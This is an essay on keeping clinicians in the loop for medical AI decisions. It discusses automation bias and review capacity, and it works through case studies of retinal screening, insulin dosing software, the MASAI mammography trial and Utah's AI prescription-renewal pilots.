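# Human-in-the-loop decision making in medicine as a design constraint on AI systems

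## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

In medicine, a human in the loop is a person, usually a doctor or nurse, who must make or approve a decision prepared by an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. The decision may be a diagnosis, a treatment, a hospital discharge or an insurer's agreement to pay. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

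Toro-Tobon describes a routine encounter in which an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormone disorders, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. She has to decide what to do during clinic, while other patients wait. If she accepts the output, the patient may go through an unnecessary biopsy and treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify leaving the nodule alone. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment has been delayed and she faces liability for the delay.

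A clinician's approval is meant to stop a wrong AI output from reaching the patient. That works only if she can tell a wrong output from a right one and if refusing it is a practical option. Toro-Tobon calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably correct the errors of complex software.

### In, on and over the loop

Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, that the vocabulary is unsettled. The important question for a designer is how much power the clinician has over the outcome.

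*Clinical AI in Radiology* describes an arrangement in which a radiologist edits an AI-drafted report before it enters the patient's record. She is in the loop, since nothing takes effect until she has finished. She can therefore change the outcome for every patient, but this takes her time on every case.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of prostate cancer software, describes a system that rules out cancer on some MRI scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. A user who notices a poor image, or a result that does not fit the scan, can override the software and call in a radiologist. People can correct only the scans that the software sends them or where they notice a problem, so a confident but wrong "no cancer" result can go unreviewed.

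A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and need not see individual cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders a model to be retrained. They classify this as "compliance oversight", but it also fits the definition of a human over the loop. Retraining protects future patients but doesn't help a patient whose scan the model has already misread.

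The labels for these arrangements can mislead. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in command" for a person with ultimate authority over a system, yet its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is ordinary in-the-loop review. A better test is what happens if the person does nothing, because an in-the-loop decision waits for them while an on-the-loop decision goes ahead. A hospital can also combine the arrangements. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, frontline doctors review the flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's performance after installation.

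### Which decisions, and why a person

A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's health, access to care or finances. Obvious examples are choosing a life-altering treatment and withdrawing care, which emergency physician Imamu Tomlinson named when Tom's Guide interviewed him for *AI could transform healthcare for the better*.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies single cells in bone marrow samples. Under World Health Organization criteria, a diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. If the model gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, the software will typically report "plasma cell" and leave out the uncertainty. One cell hardly matters, but when a patient is near the 10% threshold, a series of such classifications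 can decide whether they start chemotherapy.

People want a human in such decisions for three different reasons, and much of the confusion about oversight comes from treating them as one.

The most familiar reason to keep a clinician in the loop is to catch errors. This reason weakens as AI systems become more accurate, because the clinician has fewer errors to find and more chances to wrongly change a correct output.

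A clinician in the loop also weighs what matters to the patient. Two people may have the same nodule with the same probability of cancer. One cannot sleep for worry and wants the biopsy; the other is 88, has a failing heart and would rather be left in peace. Greater diagnostic accuracy cannot settle whether either should have the biopsy. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue more generally in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that although AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome remain human work.

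A separate reason to keep a clinician in the loop is that someone has to be answerable for the outcome. According to *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, patients should be able to find out who answers for a consequential decision, ask that person to reconsider it, understand the reasons and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. There is little evidence that any hospital's arrangement achieves this. A review of AI in nursing, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

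In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. The figure does not show which of the reasons for oversight they had in mind, which matters because a design can satisfy one and fail the others.

A radiologist who audits scans from another building may be excellent at catching errors, but she never meets the patient and cannot weigh his wishes. A family doctor who discusses a computed risk score with a patient she has known for years can fit the decision to his life but cannot tell whether the score is wrong. A doctor who signs a hundred AI-drafted discharge notes at the end of a shift adds little beyond her signature. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which uses the discharge of newborns as its test case, finds that responsibility, the ability to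 verify and authority can belong to different people. Bedside staff, family and records hold the information about the baby, while a professional remains responsible for the final note after software has drafted it. Someone who spots a problem may have no control over the decision.

Keeping a clinician in the loop can leave the clinician with the blame for a failure that began in the machine. Kandikatla and Radeljić adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for this outcome, after the part of a car that folds to absorb the force of a crash.

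### Automation bias

Automation bias is a well-documented obstacle to catching errors. It is the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss what it omits, despite evidence against it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines two forms of it. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

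The idea comes from research on aviation. Crashes continued after autopilots were introduced, partly because imperfect automation made crews complacent. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultation, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who explain that people given automated cues become less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, gives the example of the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to maintain speed, not realising they had misconfigured it, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

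In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, found both commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss problems the software fails to flag. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those who had no software. Omission errors were more common than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions.

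The findings an AI tool misses deserve more attention than they usually get, because requiring a clinician to approve the tool's output does not catch them. An endocrinologist can reject a flag on a harmless cyst, but if the tool misses a cancer, there is no flag to reject, and a clinician who has learned to wait for flags may not look.

Telling clinicians to stay alert will not fix automation bias. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. All of these conditions are present when a good product is used in a busy hospital. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes that various measures can reduce the bias but none reliably removes it.

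### The person as a design constraint

If clinicians' vigilance is limited, the system has to work within that limit. To treat the clinician as a design constraint, the designer first establishes what a competent person can judge in the time available, then builds the system so that it never requires more. This limits the volume, speed and form of the system's output.

The time clinicians have limits how many cases they can review properly. Suppose a tool flags 120 scans a day and a radiologist needs six minutes to judge each one, for a total of twelve hours. A department with four hours to spare can properly review only 40 scans. If the tool keeps sending 120, the department nominally still has a human in the loop, but each scan gets only two minutes of review.

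Hospital executives have begun to calculate how many clinicians their AI tools will require. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care told a conference that before his organisation introduces a tool for reading heart ultrasounds, for instance, it works out how many more cardiologists it would need. *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also quotes Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, who said that humans are "terrible at vigilance" of algorithms and that there are not enough people to do it. At Jefferson Health, staff built a system that searches the past year's MRI scans for neurological conditions, and it found more cases than the team could handle. Hospitals need capacity for follow-up care as well as review, because a correct flag does little for a patient who cannot get an appointment.

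Keeping a clinician in the loop limits how fast a system can act, because its output cannot take effect until someone competent has judged the case. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that this wait can do harm in an emergency. If a decision cannot wait, the designer should choose another arrangement and defend it openly. A three-second approval would only hide the fact that the system is autonomous, since its output would take effect without anyone reviewing the case.

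Gitau wants the bone marrow software to show its confidence, refer ambiguous cells to an expert instead of classifying them, and make disagreement easy. The endocrinologist's tool makes disagreement hard, because only disagreeing takes extra work. Gitau's proposals rest on argument rather than trial results. Ong and colleagues also warn that overly detailed explanations can produce unwarranted trust.

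Keeping a clinician in the loop takes more than a signature at the end, which shows only that a case passed a checkpoint. To be able to change anything, the signer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene, according to a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. *Beyond Automation* observes that without such conditions, a process can be formally human-in-the-loop and still be led by the machine.

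Some critics doubt that redesigning the clinician's role will be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the *Lancet* Viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, describe current oversight as closer to "symbolic reassurance" than to protection. They add that it is unrealistic to assume a reviewer is always available in many poorer countries, where clinicians carry enormous patient loads. They would shift liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II also thinks oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on the individual clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Their case is strongest where a hospital cannot supply the time or expertise for review, because a design that depends on that review is ruled out there, even if a clinician signs off.

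### The "fundamental theorem" of informatics

Much of the confidence in human review rests on an older expectation that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. This expectation is often called the fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics, but the theorem Charles Friedman published in 2009 was more modest. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) reports it as the claim that a person working with an information resource is better than *the same person* unassisted.

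Friedman's claim is that a clinician working with a system performs better than the clinician alone. The popular version adds that the pair also performs better than the system alone, which does not follow. If, out of 100 cases, the clinician is right in 80, the system in 92 and the pair in 87, Friedman's claim holds, but putting the clinician in charge of the system's answers has led to five fewer correct decisions than the system alone would have made.

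*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that AI systems alone can outperform doctors who have access to those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. It interprets the theorem in its stronger form and says that these results contradict it. The article also acknowledges that many of the doctors had never used advanced generative AI, and that such tasks capture only part of clinical practice. Payne and colleagues nonetheless extend the theorem, proposing that a health system which continuously optimises collaboration between humans and AI will outperform either alone. Their article is a viewpoint and analyses no data.

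The word "theorem" is therefore misleading. Both inequalities are empirical claims about a particular clinician, tool and task, and the prescribing experiment shows that even the modest one can fail when the software is wrong. A fair test compares the clinician alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases. It must also score the system's wrong outputs separately, as trials of error detection do, because a tool that is usually right can raise the average of the two together even if the clinician catches almost none of its mistakes.

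## Choosing which decisions a person must make

Designers need to consider more than accuracy when choosing which decisions should wait for a clinician. Two errors that count equally in a test can do very different amounts of harm, and some decisions have no correct answer to score against. A designer therefore has to sort decisions by the harm an error could do, and by whether a correct answer exists, before choosing who makes them.

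### A sorting procedure

Most clinical tasks involve several decisions. In breast screening, someone reads the image, decides whether to call the woman back for more tests, decides whether to order a biopsy, and recommends a treatment. Software that is safe for reading the image may be unsafe for recommending the treatment. The designer therefore splits the task into its decisions and asks four questions about each to determine whether a person must make it.

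1. What is the worst a wrong output could plausibly do, and how long would anyone have to undo it? False alarms and misses need separate answers. If grave harm would set in before anyone noticed the error, a person has to approve the output first. If there are weeks in which to correct it, a later check may do.
2. Would two well-informed patients with the same facts choose differently? If they would, the decision belongs to the patient and a clinician who can discuss it, however accurate the software is.
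3. Can the reviewer who is actually available tell a wrong output from a right one, with the information and the minutes she has? If she cannot, her approval protects nobody.
4. How many of these decisions arrive each day? If reviewing them all would take more hours than the staff have, someone must choose which cases a person sees.

Case volume is the last consideration because a shortage of reviewers doesn't make a fatal error less serious. A shortage can justify sending fewer cases through the software or giving routine cases less attention. The hardest cases are those where an error could cause grave harm and nobody can verify the output in time. Neither human review nor autonomy works there, so the designer has to change the task, for example by barring the software from handling any patient without a recent blood test.

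Applied to three decisions, the questions give three different arrangements.

| | Reading a screening mammogram | Changing an insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | Withdrawing life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, and time to undo it | A false alarm leads to more tests; a missed cancer can grow until symptoms appear or the next screening | Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours; too little usually does its harm over weeks or longer | Death |
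| Patient's values | Matter little for the reading, a great deal for what follows | Matter for the blood sugar target, hardly at all for each dose | Central |
| Can a reviewer verify it? | Yes for a spot the software marks; less reliably for a cancer it leaves unmarked | Yes, if the dose follows a fixed rule | Only in part, because it rests on a forecast |
| Volume | Very high, with few cancers | Frequent for each patient | Low |
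| Arrangement | Software can set how much human reading an image gets | A clinician sets the plan and limits; software works out doses | Clinicians decide each case with the patient or family |

The insulin column shows why splitting a task helps. An 85-year-old who lives alone may accept higher blood sugar to avoid collapsing from low blood sugar, while a 40-year-old may want tighter control to protect his eyes and kidneys. Doctor and patient make that choice when they agree on a target, which seldom changes. After that, raising a dose by two units is mostly arithmetic.

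Software could still inform a decision about life support by estimating the patient's chance of recovery, but that estimate is hard to check even afterwards. If doctors withdraw treatment because the software predicted death, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A model could therefore appear highly accurate for years even if it was wrong about patients who would have recovered.

### Eye screening with no human reader

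Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, can cause blindness. Some clinics can now screen for it with an autonomous system that reads photographs of the retina and gives a result that no specialist checks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the main trial, which included 900 people with diabetes. The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both figures met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

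Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates the software finds 87 of them and misses 13, and it also flags about 84 healthy people. An eye specialist examines everyone the clinic refers, so a person checks the false alarms, but nobody checks the 13 missed cases. The next chance to catch those is the next screening, so the arrangement depends on the disease progressing slowly and on patients coming back. A clinic that installs the software without a system for recalling patients takes on more risk than the trial figures indicate.

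Leaving the person out is defensible here because of the answer to the third question, on verification. Nobody in an ordinary clinic can read a retinal photograph reliably, which is why the software is useful there. A family doctor who had to approve each result could not judge whether it was right. However, the trial measured the software's accuracy, not whether fewer people go blind.

### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

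UpDoc is software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the FDA's clearance letter is dated 23 December 2025, and the product uses large language models that talk directly to patients.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that tells patients what insulin dose to inject, using a dose-adjustment rule chosen by their clinician. The clinician also chooses the type of insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose and the blood sugar target, and sets the instructions for blood sugar that is too low or too high. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connects a glucose meter. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

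A clinician might let the software raise a dose by two units whenever the average morning reading stays above target, up to a maximum of 40 units. The software can then go from 20 units to 22 without her approval. She has no time to review every dose for 300 patients, but she can judge one plan for each. Under the definitions used so far, she is over the loop for each dose and in the loop for the plan.

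The limits restrict the size of a dosing error but don't prevent one. A dose of 30 units is within the maximum but may still be far too much for someone who has stopped eating, so the plan also needs rules for stopping. Rajiva Gupta, a physician writing in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, notes that the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Inputs can also be wrong. If a patient says "one-forty" and the software records 240, a correct rule will raise the dose for no reason, and the clinician's maximum won't stop this until the dose reaches it.

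The published evidence for UpDoc is thin. The entry for "clinical studies" in the FDA summary is "not applicable". The agency cleared the product because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin-dosing system, d-Nav, and because the company supplied software documentation and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely. The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, traces the product to a trial of a voice-based insulin assistant that ended in 2022. UpDoc's maker did not present its platform publicly until January 2024, when reports described it as using several language models, so the trial is at best indirect evidence for the product patients now use.

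The clearance also lets the company make certain changes later under an agreed plan, including updating the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can configure. The clinician still sets the limit for each patient, but a clinic that relies on the built-in maximum to guard against typing errors should check it after every update.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.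 In the AI group, the software sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. A system that cut workload by missing cancers would raise this rate. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

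Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% without, but it did not improve for in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that in an earlier analysis of the same women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If every reading counts as equal work, nearly nine in ten images went to one radiologist instead of two. In comments quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers said the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten waits for patients.

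MASAI is good evidence for giving radiologists less to read, but at least one still read every image. Software for prostate MRI goes further by issuing confident "no cancer" results as final diagnoses. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives a 12.5% cut in workload as an example of what this filtering can achieve, which is much less than in MASAI even though the step is more drastic. Removing the second reader from most images can save more work than removing the only reader from a few, and it leaves someone who could notice a mistake.

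The software in the MASAI trial both sorted the images and helped radiologists read them, so the results cannot show how well the sorting would work alone. None of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far it can reduce clinicians' involvement over time. In January 2026, Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

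Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how the software handles a prescription renewal. The software confirms who the patient is and that they are in Utah, then asks about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, changes in health and other medicines. It checks for drug interactions and other warning signs, and refers any problem to a clinician. If it finds none, it is designed to send the renewal straight to the pharmacy, for $4.

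In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals, a doctor still approves every renewal first, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in October 2026 (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*). This is the first of three phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample of decisions in phase two and use random sampling in phase three. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) adds that the later review happens after the fact. The pilot would then change from human-in-the-loop to autonomous for most patients.

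#### What the early figures show

Utah has published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

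Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would hold back about 65 of them. In phase two, those 65 would go to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include six or seven of them.

Doctronic also has a more favorable figure. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had held back, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise agreement, because no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, and a second physician might have objected to some of them. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

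Agreement between the physicians and the AI is also weaker evidence that a decision is right if both lack the same information. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but does not reliably show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision last week to stop the drug. Without the full medical record, even a careful reviewer cannot catch an error that only that record would reveal.

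#### Sorting the drugs

The same memorandum contains a worked example of sorting within a single task. The pilot covers about 190 drugs and leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to some of the remaining drugs, officials proposed stricter treatment for several:

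- They wanted to remove flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, along with similar drugs.
- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which prevents clots, the software should ask about bleeding before each renewal and refer any "yes" to a physician. The first supply should last 30 days, and the patient should see a physician at around day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year after that. Current laboratory results should be on file before the drug is released.
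- Short courses of steroids should never renew automatically.

These proposals fit the sorting procedure well. A bleed in the brain leaves no time to correct a mistake, so the check has to come first, and the reviewer has a laboratory result to verify. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs from the list.

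For the pilot as a whole, officials decided to encourage access to medical records without requiring it. They argued that the riskiest drugs were already off the list and that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. The state had already relied on the second reason in April, KUER reports, when it refused the Utah Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend the pilot. That reason can justify running phase one, but it no longer applies in phase two, so the decision to move on needs its own evidence.

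Officials make a stronger argument when they compare the software with what it would replace. Covering clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and running out of blood pressure tablets also harms patients. The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see the patient, and a full record matters most in long-term illness. About three months into the pilot, the same office said on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

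#### When to reduce review

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals by letting software write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them weekly, after the software has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can advance to the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the software misses no "hard stop", a condition that means a patient should not be prescribed the drug.

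The separate rule for hard stops is sensible, because an overall agreement rate can hide a few dangerous errors among many harmless choices. But a test on 100 patients gives little evidence about rare conditions. If ten of them have a hard stop, software that misses a quarter of such patients would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a blood thinner, where the number of test patients with the dangerous condition matters far more than the total.

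The same problem affects Doctronic's threshold, though accounts of it differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes physician review for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore says it covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Under the first version, the software could meet the threshold after handling only a few patients on a given drug.

Utah seems to have learned from the first pilot. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KPCW that a new prescription renewal scheme run by August AI adds outside evaluators, better links to medical records and a formula for deciding which prescriptions are too risky (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

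### The case for taking the person out

If human reviewers made outcomes worse, phasing them out would improve care as well as save resources. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* takes this possibility seriously because AI alone has outperformed doctors using AI on complex reasoning tests. Other results also favor AI. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, the researcher Thomas Buckley describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 models, since superseded, outperformed physicians on six reasoning tasks, including assessing new emergency patients and planning their care. Gupta cites a study in which an autonomous system, MIRA, correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

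Medicine has removed people from tasks before. Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care recalls counting blood cells under a microscope as a student, which took up to an hour per count and produced many errors. A machine now does it better, and nobody proposes that a pathologist recount every sample. Shah regards this as a model of collaboration because it relieves him of work.

But unlike the cell counter, the reasoning tests usually start from a written case, in which someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. Buckley points out that a physician may need to examine the patient or look at scans. David Liebovitz of Northwestern Medicine also mentions tone of voice and body language, which AI still cannot capture well. The tests' average scores also give every error the same weight, so a reviewer who introduces five harmless errors while preventing a fatal one lowers the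 score.

A more accurate diagnosis may not improve the patient's health. Gupta mentions a trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure. The BMJ article compares the reasoning tests to licensing examinations and calls for studies with patients in working clinics. The comparison is useful because medical graduates still spend years under supervision after passing their examinations.

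These omissions matter much less when the task is narrow. A retinal photograph contains nearly everything the software needs, and an adjustment rule needs only the readings. The case for removing the clinician is strongest for such tasks. However, the results that attract the most attention come from open-ended reasoning, where events outside the test matter most.

### What accountability requires

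In an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary quoted at length by UVA Research News, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman reply that accuracy is not enough when deciding what to do after a diagnosis. Trials and guidelines mostly reflect the kinds of patients researchers studied, but real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. For these patients, departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

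This is an argument about values and responsibility, and the release cites no data showing that accountable clinicians make better choices. Having a stake can also distort judgement. The endocrinologist who faces liability for overriding a cancer flag has a reason to order a biopsy her patient doesn't need.

Even if accepted in full, the argument does not support reviewing every case. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. A doctor who approves 200 renewals in a morning has not reasoned about each one, so a rule that requires her approval makes her take the blame for decisions she does not own in their sense. Nolla's prescriptions fail that condition even more clearly, because each one will carry a clinician's name although no person writes it.

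Their argument hardly applies to reading a retinal photograph, since the patient's goals don't alter what the image shows. Those goals do alter what happens after a positive result, and a clinician should be there to discuss it with the patient. For insulin, the clinician can meet both conditions without approving each dose, by thinking through the plan, following its results and seeing the patient again. Every decision to withdraw life support needs a person's full judgement. Under their argument, approving a recommendation isn't enough, because the clinician has to work through the choice with the patient or family.

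Prescription renewals are the difficult case, and they explain much of the dispute in Utah. Doctronic treats a renewal as the continuation of a doctor's earlier decision, while the Medical Licensing Board treats it as a new decision that requires reassessing the patient. Either can be right, depending on the drug and how much time has passed. A patient who is stable on a cholesterol drug can probably continue for another 90 days on the original doctor's judgement. After two years without an examination, that judgement may no longer fit the patient's condition. Scheduled visits, like those Utah proposed for blood thinners, limit how long renewals can rely on the earlier decision.

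One remaining objection is that the standard answer may be wrong for any given patient, and nobody can know that without looking at the case. Reviewing every case would help if the reviewer had the time and information to recognise the exceptions. Otherwise, the system has to find them through the questions it asks, random checks and a direct route for patients to reach a clinician. Nolla lets patients message a physician at any time, which helps those who realise that something is wrong, but a patient who doesn't know that her medical history matters has no reason to write.

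## Checking that the clinician can judge the decision

A reviewer with enough time and a complete record can still approve a wrong output if she lacks the skill to recognise it. Her job title is weak evidence that she has it. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) asked five board-certified cardiologists from one US hospital department to read heart ultrasounds without AI. Half the scans showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. In these first readings, one cardiologist misdiagnosed 6% of the severe cases and another misdiagnosed 54%. Either of them would satisfy a rule that "a cardiologist must approve the report".

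The designer should therefore work out what a decision requires before choosing who approves it, and then test whether that person can do it.

### Taking a decision apart

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation in her medical record and has fallen several times this year. Software that reads the record recommends a blood thinner. Atrial fibrillation lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. A blood thinner makes a stroke of this kind less likely but makes bleeding harder to stop, and a fall can cause bleeding inside the skull. Her doctor has to approve or reject the recommendation.

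Her stroke risk depends on whether she has atrial fibrillation, and on her age, blood pressure and any earlier stroke. A family doctor can add up the risk factors. Confirming the diagnosis means looking at the heart tracing, because the entry in her record may have come from a machine's reading that nobody corrected. Cardiologists read these tracings all the time, but a family doctor may be out of practice.

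Her bleeding risk depends on her kidneys, any past bleeds and her other drugs. A pharmacist may spot a dangerous combination sooner than a doctor. The cause of her falls also matters, because if her blood pressure tablets make her faint when she stands up, a lower dose may stop the falls and make the blood thinner safer. Geriatricians, who specialise in the care of older people, learn to look for such causes.

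The record may be unreliable, and it is less obvious whose job it is to check. She may take ibuprofen from the supermarket, which makes bleeding more likely. Her last kidney test may be more than a year old, and she may have told nobody about two of the falls. Her daughter or a visiting nurse might know all of this, but the cardiologist does not, and the software lacks the information. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) warns that when a system works in several steps, an early error can carry forward into an output that looks coherent. For example, if the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is wrong but every later step is correct, the recommendation will still look sensible.

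The decision also depends on what the patient wants. She may fear a stroke more than any bleed because she nursed her husband after one, or she may have decided to take no more tablets. Only she can decide what she wants, but someone has to explain both risks well enough for her to do so.

*Beyond Automation* offers a checklist of four questions for breaking a decision into parts: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the facts mean here and now. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. The last question brings in facts that a risk score leaves out, such as that the patient lives alone and might lie on the floor until morning. The checklist is a conceptual proposal, and its usefulness to clinicians has not yet been tested.

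For each consideration, the designer writes down who in the clinic is trained to judge it and whether that person will see the case before the patient gets the drug. In a small practice, the doctor might judge stroke risk and talk with the patient, and the pharmacist might check kidney function and drug combinations, while nobody checks the patient's record. The doctor's signature would hide that gap. The practice could close it by having a nurse phone the patient about falls and non-prescription drugs before the recommendation reaches the doctor.

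### Three competences and how to test them

The blood thinner decision requires skill in the clinical task, knowledge of how the system fails, and the ability to weigh values with the patient. A clinician can have any of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

#### Skill in the clinical task

A clinician who cannot do the task alone has little basis for correcting a system that does it for her. The test is to have her decide cases with known answers, without the AI and under the time limits she will face at work.

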